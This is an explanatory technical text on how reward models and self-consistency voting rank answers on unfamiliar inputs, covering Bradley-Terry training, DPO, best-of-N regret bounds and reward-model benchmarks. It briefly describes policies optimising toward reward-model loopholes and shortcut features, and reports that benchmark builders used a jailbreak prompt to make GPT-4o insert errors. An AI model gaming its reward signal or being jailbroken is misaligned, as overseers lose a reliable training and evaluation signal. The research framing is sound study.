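# How reward models and self-consistency order answers outside their training data

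## Reward models, preference pairs and unfamiliar inputs

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers use it in place of human judges. People can compare thousands of pairs of answers, but training a language model (called the policy) requires scores for far more text than anyone could read. As a result, people have judged almost none of the answers that a reward model scores in use.

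Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that any training set covers only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so a reward model has to generalise to the rest. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible texts of ten tokens, and answers usually run to hundreds of tokens. Reward models often generalise well enough to be useful, but it is less certain that they will when new prompts or answers differ systematically from those in the training data.

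Developers can also rank answers without a trained judge. In a method called self-consistency, they sample several answers from one language model and trust the most common one. The method works only for some tasks, but it is a natural comparison for reward models because it has no training set of human judgements that an input could fall outside.

### Learning from comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers usually collect preference pairs. They take a language model that can already follow instructions, have it write two answers to each prompt, and ask labellers which is better. Each pair consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The ranking can also come from a known right answer or from another language model's judgement, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) note in *RewardBench 2*. The reward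 model usually starts as a copy of the language model, with an extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number.

No labeller ever writes down a score, though, so something has to connect scores to choices. That is the job of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength r, and that the probability of A beating B depends on the two strengths like this:

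P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B 0.5, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, these scores correspond to about a 73% chance that a labeller would choose A.

Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

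loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and the developer averages it over all pairs. If the labeller did choose A in the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller chose B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and the next update will move the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69, whichever answer won.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same prediction as 1.5 and 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 1.5 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 1.5 on one prompt does not necessarily mark a better answer than a 0.5 on another. The training data determine an ordering of answers to the same prompt.

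A reward model can also lower its loss by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers in the training set, whether or not that feature is why the chosen answer won. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, give length as an example. If labellers more often chose the longer answer, a reward model can do well on its training data partly by measuring length, and then misjudge answers on data where longer answers are not usually better. They add that reward models are especially prone to this, because human judgements cost money and the training sets are usually small.

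### What the scores are for

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) groups the uses of reward models into reinforcement learning, selecting among finished answers, and producing training data. A wrong score causes a different problem in each use.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Over many thousands of updates, this becomes a search for answers the reward model scores highly, whether or not they are good. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a fixed reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. According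 to Rafailov and colleagues, one reason for the penalty is to keep the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate.

The penalty slows the drift but does not end it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and how well it does on answers from the trained policy. The optimised policy writes different kinds of answers from those the labellers compared. If it hits on lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the comparisons, the reward model has to extrapolate. Reinforcement learning therefore produces unfamiliar inputs for the reward model even when the prompts stay the same.

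Best-of-N does not change the policy. The developer samples N answers to a prompt, scores each, and keeps the one with the highest score. This is simple, but a single scoring error can determine the result. With N = 16, a reward model can rank fifteen answers perfectly, and the developer will still keep a bad sixteenth answer if the model scores it above the rest.

Developers can also use scores to build new preference pairs. They sample a batch of answers, mark the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and train the policy on the pair. In experiments on maths and logic puzzles, *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs built this way, using the public reward model ArmoRM, with pairs built from votes. If the worse answer scores higher, this method trains the policy to prefer it.

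The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced as a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their derivation begins with the penalised objective just described. For any given reward, one can write down the policy that is best under that objective: it takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the total is 1. Solving that equation for r gives the reward in terms of the policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses nothing but differences between answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward:

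r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

In this formula x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π_ref the reference model. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it used to be. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

DPO loss = −log σ( r̂(x, y_chosen) − r̂(x, y_rejected) )

When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on each pair is 0.69, the value for a tie. If β = 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards become about 0.35 and −0.35, the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred rises to two in three, and the loss falls to 0.41. The trained policy is also an implicit reward model. Anyone who has both it and the reference model can use the formula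 to score answers that were not in any preference data, and can check how good those scores are.

### Agreement among sampled answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted language models to write out their reasoning before the answer, randomly sampled many solutions to the same question, and took a majority vote over the final answers alone.

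Suppose that eight sampled solutions to a maths problem end in 18, 18, 26, 18, 14, 18, 26 and 18. The answer 18 has five of the eight votes, a vote share of 62.5%, while 26 has 25% and 14 has 12.5%, so self-consistency returns 18. The same counts also rank any two of the solutions. One that ends in 18 ranks above one that ends in 26, and two that end in 18 tie, even if one of them used faulty reasoning.

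Wang and colleagues hypothesised that the majority answer can be trusted because sound lines of reasoning, however varied, reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. Their results fitted this hypothesis. Taking the most common answer from 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that solution, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model gave similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

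Self-consistency needs no human labels or second trained model, because a program simply counts matching strings. Wang and colleagues restrict the method to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set, so that answers can match. Even then, it needs a parser to find the answer in the text. For arithmetic, theirs took the first number after the words "The answer is". A plain vote cannot rank essays, because two good essays on the same subject will never be identical, but the method could in principle extend to open-ended text given some measure of whether two answers agree.

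Votes can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, because the policy has training data too. On a problem unlike anything in that data, the samples may scatter across different answers, or five of the eight may share one mistake. But the vote fails through the policy's own errors on the problem, whereas a reward model can fail on a problem that the policy solves easily. Researchers have also used votes as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a shared mistake more serious.

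### Correct, reversed and tied orderings

A tester can compare reward models and self-consistency by checking how each signal orders two answers to the same prompt. A gold label, which is a reference judgement that the tester treats as right, records which answer is better. The ordering is correct if the signal scores the better answer higher, reversed if it scores the worse answer higher, and a tie if the scores are equal.

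LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, define ranking accuracy as the fraction of pairs in which the preferred answer scores strictly higher than the other, so a tie counts as a miss. The treatment of ties hardly matters for a reward model, whose scores have many decimal places and seldom coincide, but it matters a great deal for votes, because eight samples allow only a few different counts. If a vote orders 60 of 100 pairs correctly, reverses 10 and ties on 30, its ranking accuracy is 60% under the strict rule, 75% if a tie earns half a point, and 86% if the tester leaves ties out. A reward model that orders 70 pairs correctly and reverses 30 beats the vote under the strict rule but loses under the other two. Which rule is fair depends on how the orderings are used, since a method that skips tied pairs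 only loses some training data, while one that trains on reversed pairs learns to prefer the worse answer.

Chance level also depends on the test. With two answers per prompt, random scores are right 50% of the time. *RewardBench 2*, a fixed test for reward models, mostly uses one right answer and three wrong ones, so random scores are right only 25% of the time. Percentages from the two formats are not comparable. A reward model that scores the right answer above a single wrong one 80% of the time would score it above all three only about 51% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

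Sometimes a reward model should score several answers almost equally. Malik and colleagues include prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones. Ordinary ranking accuracy doesn't measure the size of these gaps, so scores of 1.5 and 0.5 count the same as 1.01 and 1.00, although the two cases would have very different effects in reinforcement learning.

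### Five ways an input can be unfamiliar

An input is out-of-distribution for a reward model if it differs from the model's training data in its prompt, its answer, its difficulty or the standard used to label preferences. Researchers use the term for at least five different situations.

Most people take "unfamiliar inputs" to mean new prompts or a new domain. Liu and colleagues cite a reward model for maths reasoning that generalised fairly well to physics and chemistry but much less well to psychology and history.

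The prompts can also stay the same while the answers come from a different policy. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, Llama models tend to write a few well-structured steps while Qwen models write at greater length, so a reward model trained on one style may misjudge the other. LeVine and colleagues tested changes to prompts and answers separately, using a reward model that ranked English summaries with 72.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when they translated only the prompts into French, Spanish and German, and to 65.7% when they translated only the answers. They tested a single small model in 2023, and translation is a cruder change than a switch of policy, but the results show that the two shifts can reduce accuracy by different amounts.

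More varied training data can help a reward model judge agents built on unfamiliar models without helping it on unfamiliar benchmarks. *Divergent Paths* (2026) studies a reward model that scores whole records of an AI agent's attempt at a task. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked success scores above a randomly picked failure, with 0.5 as chance. For agents built on a model absent from the training data, the average AUROC was 0.795 when the training data came from one other model and 0.835 when it came from two, compared with about 0.86 for familiar models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the reward model did no better than an untrained encoder, however many benchmarks were in the training data.

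Inputs can become unfamiliar within a single domain when the problems get harder. Liu and colleagues report that reward models trained on school and standard competition maths problems lose accuracy on problems at the level of the AIME, a selective American contest, even though the format may be identical. This matters in practice because developers most want help telling right answers from wrong ones on hard problems.

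Wu and colleagues reworded the items of an existing test without changing their meaning or difficulty, so every ranking should have stayed the same. For instance, they changed "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" to "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" and paraphrased both answers to match. The most telling case was maths, where every correct solution in the original test put its result in a typeset box and every incorrect one put it under the heading "Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats, ranking accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%, so part of the original score had evidently depended on the box.

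The last kind of shift is a different standard of preference. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, train reward models on one dataset of helpfulness judgements and test them on another. HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful are both meant to record which answer is more helpful, but different people labelled them under different instructions, so the gold label for the same pair of answers may differ. If one set of labellers favours a brief answer and another a thorough one, no reward model that sees only the prompt and the answers can match both, and a low score on the second dataset partly reflects disagreement between the labellers.

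Real tests often mix several kinds of change. The datasets of Le and colleagues differ in their prompts, the style of their answers and the instructions given to labellers, and harder problems usually have longer answers. A drop in accuracy on such a test shows that something the reward model learned did not carry over, but finding out what requires a more controlled experiment.

### Out-of-distribution for which model?

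Whether a benchmark is out-of-distribution depends on the training data of the particular reward model, so the same benchmark can be new to one model and familiar to another. Prasad and colleagues are careful to use the term this way. ArmoRM's training data included the training portions of GSM8K and of MATH, a set of competition problems, so those two benchmarks were in-distribution for it, while ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was out-of-distribution. The labels would be reversed for a reward model trained on logic puzzles instead.

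Training data can overlap with test data by accident. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which introduces a family of public reward models, reports that about 5,000 prompts in one of its data sources might overlap with RewardBench, the standard test at the time. The developers learned this while writing the paper. They removed the affected pairs, which cut the dataset from 80,000 pairs to 77,000, and retrained their models. The paper adds that many other reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard, some near the top, had been trained on the same public datasets.

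That correction was possible because the data were open. Often they are not, and LeVine and colleagues decided against measuring distance from the training set directly because developers do not always release it. Outsiders then have to infer from a model's behaviour which inputs are familiar to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes one test for language models in general, in which researchers slightly change a benchmark's questions and see which models do worse. A large drop suggests that a model had learned the original questions or their format. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the developers may also have trained on something close to the new versions.

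## What theory says about comparisons and votes outside the training data

A reward model can fit its training comparisons as well as possible and still order unfamiliar answers wrongly, because many scoring rules that agree on the training pairs can disagree on others. Votes can go wrong for a different reason, which is that the policy itself makes errors.

### What comparisons leave open

Part of this freedom is harmless, because adding the same constant to every score on a prompt doesn't change any prediction. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) removes this ambiguity with the convention that the reward's parameters add up to zero.

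In the simplest case, each answer has its own free score, and the convention is enough to fix the scores only if a chain of comparisons connects every answer to every other. Suppose labellers compared A with B and C with D, but never compared an answer from one pair with an answer from the other. A developer could raise the scores of C and D by the same amount, however large, without changing the fit, so the data do not determine whether A is better than C.

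An unfamiliar answer appears in no training comparison, so a reward model has to score it by the features it shares with the training answers. Zhu and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as the numbers in a language model's last layer, and training sets the weights. Each comparison gives information only about the weights of the features in which its two answers differ.

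Take a reward with two features, each equal to 1 or 0:

reward = a × correctness + b × neat style

Suppose every training pair sets a correct, neat answer against a wrong, untidy one, and labellers choose the correct one 88% of the time. If a is the weight on correctness and b the weight on neatness, the score gap is a + b. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, training sets a + b to about 2 but doesn't determine a or b separately. The weights (2, 0), which reward correctness alone, have the same loss as (0, 2), which reward neatness alone, and the same ranking accuracy on any number of new test pairs of this kind.

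For a logic puzzle with one correct but untidy answer and one wrong but neat answer, the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's is a − b. The reward model with weights (2, 0) scores the correct answer 2 points higher, and the one with weights (0, 2) scores it 2 points lower. The weights (1, 1) fit the training data just as well and produce a tie. A million more training pairs like the existing ones would measure a + b more precisely but would not determine a − b. Comparisons between correct and wrong answers that are both untidy would measure a directly.

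In this small example, gradient descent from zero changes both weights by the same amount and arrives at (1, 1). In a neural network, the result depends on how the network represents correctness and neatness, which the comparisons do not control. The boxed maths answers that Wu and colleagues reformatted are a real example of the same problem, since format and correctness went together until the reformatting separated them.

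### Coverage

Zhu and colleagues also work out how quickly the weights improve with more data. Let v be the error in the fitted weights and x_i the difference between the two answers' features in training pair i. Their result limits the quantity

(1/n) × Σ (v · x_i)²

which is the mean squared error in the score gaps on the n training pairs. With high probability its square root is at most a constant times √(d/n), where d is the number of features (leaving out a small term for the confidence level). Four times as many pairs therefore halve the guaranteed error. But if v is at right angles to every x_i, the quantity is zero however large v is. In the example above, the error (1, −1) is of this kind.

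The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features, that its size has a known limit, and that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. All three assumptions favour the reward model. Developers usually train the features too, and for general nonlinear rewards the paper's bound includes a term that does not shrink with more data.

Even under these assumptions, a good fit does not guarantee a good choice of answer. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four answers to one prompt:

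| Answer | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The true weights on the two features are −1 and 0.1. All but one of the n training comparisons are between A and B, which differ only in the second feature, so these comparisons are enough to estimate its weight well. The remaining comparison, between B and C, is the only evidence about the first weight. C is better by 1 point, but a noisy labeller has about a 27% chance of choosing B. If the labeller chooses B, the fitted first weight is positive, and either A or B gets the highest score, although D is better than both by at least 1 point. The expected loss from picking the top-scoring answer therefore never falls below 0.1, however many times labellers compare A with B.

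The paper's remedy is pessimism, which means the developer uses the lowest reward for an answer that is reasonably consistent with the data, rather than the best estimate. Because comparisons give only differences in reward, the developer has to measure this uncertainty relative to some reference answer. If C is the reference, A and B lose many points because they depend on the poorly measured first weight, while D depends only on the well-measured second one. With high probability, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This guarantee requires the data to cover the features of the best answers well, but not those of every bad answer.

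Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model as a practical way to get some of this caution. But pessimism cannot supply missing information. In the puzzle example, with a wrong and untidy answer as the reference, the two answers lose the same number of points, so their order does not change. A label on that pair would help much more. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking labellers to compare the pairs whose feature differences are least well covered by past data.

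### Small average errors and large losses

A reward model can have a very low average error despite limited coverage. Suppose a language model writes a certain kind of nonsense once in 10,000 answers. A reward model gives this nonsense the top score of 1, though its true reward is 0, and scores everything else perfectly. The reward model's mean squared error is only 0.0001. But it would select the nonsense whenever the samples included it, which would happen on about 0.16% of prompts with best-of-16 and about 63% with best-of-10,000.

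Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that this can happen in general. They assume that a reward model's scores have a root-mean-square error of ε on the answers that a language model typically writes to a prompt. They then measure regret, which is the average true reward of some good comparison policy minus that of the answers the developer selects. Up to a constant, the regret of best-of-N is at most

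R × C × log(R/ε) / N + ε√N

provided that N is large enough relative to C. Here R is the largest possible reward. C measures coverage: it is the average, over the comparison policy's answers, of how many times likelier that policy is to write the answer than the original model. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model badly overrates.

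The rising term describes a loss that can actually occur. For a given ε and N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with good coverage where best-of-N loses about ε√N, apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that every selection method that can only sample answers and look up their scores and probabilities has a regret of at least ¼ε√C on some problems. If C is 100 and ε is 0.02, that minimum is 0.05, two and a half times the typical scoring error.

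These worst-case results show that such problems exist, but not that ordinary reward models make their errors in the worst places. The pattern does occur in practice, though. When Huang and colleagues used the OASST reward model to select answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the scores of the selected answers kept rising. They also propose a pessimistic selection method that matches the general limit up to a constant, and its guarantee does not get worse as N grows.

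Squared error is an odd measure for a reward model trained on comparisons, because multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the selected answer. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, therefore repeat the analysis with pairwise error. They draw two typical answers and count 1 if the reward model reverses their true order, ½ if it ties two answers that are not equally good, and 0 otherwise. The pairwise error is the average of these counts. If the true rewards have no ties, it equals one minus the ranking accuracy, where a tie in the model's scores earns half a point.

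Sriraman and Block replace average reward with win rate, the chance that the selected answer beats an ordinary sample from the original model. Best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely, because the answer must first appear among the N samples. An ordering error of ε on typical answers can therefore grow to at most Nε on selected ones. The full bound on lost win rate has one term of about N × ε × log(1/ε) and another for coverage. They prove that with a well-chosen N, best-of-N is as good as any method of this kind can be in the worst case, apart from a logarithmic factor.

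This is a better result for best-of-N than the one for average reward, but it requires a very accurate reward model. With a pairwise error of 1%, and leaving out the unspecified constant, the first term passes 1 at N = 22. No win rate can exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing from there on, though actual performance may be much better. The guarantee does not get worse with more samples if the developer fixes a fraction in advance and picks at random from that top fraction of answers, such as the top 50 of 1,000, instead of always taking the highest-ranked one.

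Sriraman and Block prove that low ordering error also places no limit on how much average reward a developer can lose. Suppose ordinary answers have rewards between 0 and 1, one answer in a thousand has a reward of 1,000, and the reward model ranks that answer last. The pairwise error is only about 0.2%. A policy that wrote the rare answer 1% of the time would average a reward of at least 10, while best-of-N would almost never select it and would average about 1 at most. Missing the rare answer lowers the win rate by at most one percentage point. Ranking accuracy is therefore much more informative when the aim is to win comparisons than when a few answers matter far more than the rest.

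Both papers define the error separately for each prompt, on answers from the original language model. If the prompt is unfamiliar, a developer may not know how large ε is, and a low average error on familiar prompts doesn't limit it.

### When a majority is right

Self-consistency does not learn from comparisons, so it does not have these problems. Its accuracy depends on how often the policy reaches the right answer and on which answers the policy gives when it is wrong.

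Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of K independent samples is right with probability p. If K is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

V = Σ (K choose c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(K − c), for c from (K + 1)/2 to K

With seven samples, the majority is right if at least four of them are right. For p = 0.6, the probabilities of exactly four, five, six and seven right samples are about 29.0%, 26.1%, 13.1% and 2.8%, which add up to 71%. For p = 0.4, the same calculation gives 29%. With 101 samples, the two totals become about 98% and 2%. Under the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, a larger sample makes the majority more likely to be right when p is above one half and less likely when p is below it.

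The threshold of one half applies only when there are two possible answers. With more, the most frequent answer can win with far less than half the votes. If each sample is right 40% of the time and the other 60% divides equally among six wrong answers, the right answer wins a seven-sample vote about 67% of the time, assuming random tie-breaks, compared with 29% when all the errors land on one wrong answer. Wang and colleagues hoped for scattered errors like these when they proposed self-consistency. The vote orders a preference pair correctly as long as the right answer gets more votes than the wrong answer in that pair, even if a third answer gets the most.

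The argument fails when samples share errors, which an average accuracy can hide. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time on half of a set of two-answer questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 60%, for which the formula gave 71%. But a seven-sample vote is right 99.7% of the time on the first half and 12.6% on the second, or about 56% overall, so voting slightly lowers accuracy. The samples are independent given the question but not across questions, because one wrong sample makes it more likely that the question is one the policy usually gets wrong.

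Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, measured how often wrong answers coincide. They sampled one answer per model to each of 500 competition maths problems. When they ran Qwen2.5-7B twice with different random seeds, both answers were wrong on 25.4% of the problems and were the same wrong answer on 5.2%, about a fifth of the joint failures. When they paired Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, from a different developer, both models were wrong on 28.6% but gave the same wrong answer on only 1.8%, about a sixteenth of the joint failures. When both answers were wrong, they usually differed, but two samples from one model shared a mistake much more often than samples from two models.

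### Training on one's own majority

A wrong majority produces one wrong answer, because a vote does not change the policy. If developers use the majority as a reward, the mistake also affects the next vote. Yang and colleagues analyse this for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

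Let p be the probability of the correct answer, and let C of the K samples be correct. If C is more than half of K, the correct samples earn a reward of 1 and the wrong ones 0. If C is less than half, the rewards are the other way round. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. After this step the update to the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), is proportional to

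sign(C − K/2) × √(C(K − C)) / K

The sign of the update depends only on which answer has the majority. Averaged over all possible groups of seven samples, the update is about +0.17 if p is 0.6 and −0.17 if p is 0.4. Yang and colleagues prove that the average always has the same sign as p − ½. They pair each outcome with c correct samples out of K with the outcome that has K − c. The two updates have equal size and opposite signs, and the outcome in which the more likely answer has the majority is more probable.

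The point p = 0.5 is therefore unstable. The average update there is zero, but p rises towards 1 if it starts above 0.5 and falls towards 0 if it starts below, so training strengthens whichever answer already leads. The updates also stop when all the samples agree, because GRPO's updates depend on differences in reward between samples. This means the reward can't correct a mistake that every sample makes.

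In the earlier example, the policy was right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. By the end of training, it would get all of the first half right and all of the second half wrong, so its accuracy would fall from 60% to 50%.

The analysis follows one prompt in isolation, combines all wrong answers into one, uses average updates of vanishingly small size, and ignores the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Combining the wrong answers matters most for the exact threshold. If the wrong answers are spread out, a correct answer with a probability of 40% can get the most votes, and training would then usually make it more likely. Following one prompt also leaves out the possibility that practice on an easy problem may teach a policy something that helps on a harder one. The analysis does explain how a majority-vote reward can make a policy more consistent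 without making it more accurate.

Yang and colleagues propose having two models train each other, rewarding each for matching the other's majority answer. Under the same assumptions and with equal learning rates, both models end up correct on a prompt if their starting probabilities of answering it correctly add up to more than 1, and wrong if the sum is less than 1. Suppose one model starts at 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.2 on the rest, and the other has these probabilities reversed. Each would finish with 50% accuracy if trained separately, but both would reach 100% by training each other, since the sum is 1.1 on every prompt.

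Exchanging votes enlarges the set of starting points from which both models become correct, as the paper states, but it enlarges the set from which both become wrong by the same amount. A model that starts at 0.8 would reach the correct answer by itself, but a partner that starts at 0.1 would pull it towards the wrong one. Exchanging votes helps if the stronger model on each prompt favours the correct answer strongly enough to outweigh the weaker model's error.

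### Where each signal fails

In the puzzle example, a reward model that learned the weights (0, 2) scores the neat wrong answer higher. A learned reward fails this way where the training comparisons never separated the features that matter. Neatness doesn't affect a vote, which orders the pair correctly as long as the right answer is more common. If most samples share the same mistake, the vote is wrong, while a reward model with the weights (2, 0) still scores the correct answer higher, however rare it is.

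More data of the same kind solves neither problem, because extra comparisons only measure a + b more precisely and extra samples only make a wrong majority more certain. A reward model needs comparisons that separate features that previously occurred together, and a vote needs samples whose errors are less alike, perhaps from another model.

At least in the linear case, a developer may notice the reward model's problem in advance, without a gold label, by checking whether the training data cover the feature difference between two new answers. Votes allow no such check, because a vote share of five out of seven looks the same whether the five matching answers are right or wrong. The reward model and the vote may also favour the same wrong answer if the language model that the reward model started from has learned the same error as the policy.

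## Fixed tests of response pairs

Developers who cannot see a reward model's training data can still check how it orders answers that someone else has labelled. A fixed test, or benchmark, is a published set of prompts, each with better and worse answers. Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on human preferences held back from training. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) point out that labellers disagree so often that accuracy levels off between 60% and 70%. They and later researchers therefore preferred answers that a program, a reference solution or a careful reader can show to be right or wrong.

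### Turning a question into a pair

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) describe a way to build response pairs from any set of questions with an automatic checker. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o, then a leading model, and checked each one. They dropped the questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for each of the rest. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on college-level knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

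If a strong model wrote every right answer and a weak model every wrong one, a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. JudgeBench prevents this by taking both answers in a pair from the same model. A reward model can't rely on length either, because right answers average 562 tokens and wrong ones 561. If the checker rejected correct answers over their formatting, a reward model could also score well by judging formatting, so Tan and colleagues had a second language model grade the answers and discarded those on which it disagreed with the checker.

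Using answers from a single model puts that model at a disadvantage as a judge, because the pairs come from questions it answers inconsistently. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the test with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell slightly, from 56.6% to 53.9%, so the new pairs were probably harder in general as well.

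The 98 reasoning pairs are the closest of these to the logic puzzles on which researchers have compared reward models with self-consistency. Their questions come from LiveBench, a benchmark whose maintainers regularly add questions. Its sources include Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines, for example, who lives in which house. The published scores combine all 98 pairs, with no separate score for the puzzles.

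### RewardBench and its successor

The original RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, mostly from earlier datasets: 358 on chat, 456 on harder chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning (maths and code). The overall score also includes several older sets of human preferences at half weight. In the 447 maths pairs, the right solution is a human-written reference and the wrong one comes from a language model. Wu and colleagues found that a typeset box in these pairs revealed which answer was correct.

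The Allen Institute for AI, which led the RewardBench project, listed Starling-RM-34B first among the top models in its launch announcement, *RewardBench*. In the ranking by Lambert and colleagues, Starling-RM-34B scores 81.4%, while ArmoRM scores 89.0% overall and 97.3% on reasoning. Other leading reward models from the same leaderboard scored at most 64.3% on JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues suspect leakage, because many developers train reward models on PRM800K, the dataset that supplied RewardBench's maths pairs. But JudgeBench's questions are also harder, and its answers come from a single author, so leakage alone does not account for the gap.

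Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Except for the questions with several correct answers, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The source of the labels depends on the domain:

| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers decided which answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree |
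| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote among models, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | Written rubrics and a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote and checked the answers, with help from AI models |

Malik and colleagues used a form of self-consistency to produce the initial maths labels. They sampled five answers from each of eight models and took the most common answer as the provisional gold label. They then checked every item by hand, because automatic matching often failed when answers differed in units or rounding.

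In the precise instructions domain, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise, a poor answer that obeyed the constraint might be compared with an excellent one that broke it, and it would be unclear which was better. Most other domains use answers from many models, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank the outputs of their own base model higher than other reward models do. If a single model wrote all the answers, the test could favour reward models built on that model.

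### Subtle errors in attractive prose

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies style and correctness separately. It has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, maths and code, and GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers. The labels come from unit tests for code and from reference answers for maths. For chat, the researchers used a jailbreak prompt to make GPT-4o insert factual errors, and human annotators checked the result.

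Each right and wrong answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown such as headings and lists. Comparing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of them ("normal"), the right answer is more elaborate in three ("easy"), and the wrong answer is more elaborate in three ("hard").

In one example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat 4.48 points. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false and lowered its score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raised its score to 4.66.

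Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best average in 2024, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard maths it scored 28.4%, below the 50% that random scores would get. This means it rated the more elaborate wrong solution higher about 70% of the time. A reward with a large weight on neatness, like the one in the theoretical example, would do the same.

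SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as an implicit reward model, seems to have had the opposite bias, favouring plainer answers. It scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones. The hard score alone would make it look resistant to style.

### When the best answer depends on the user

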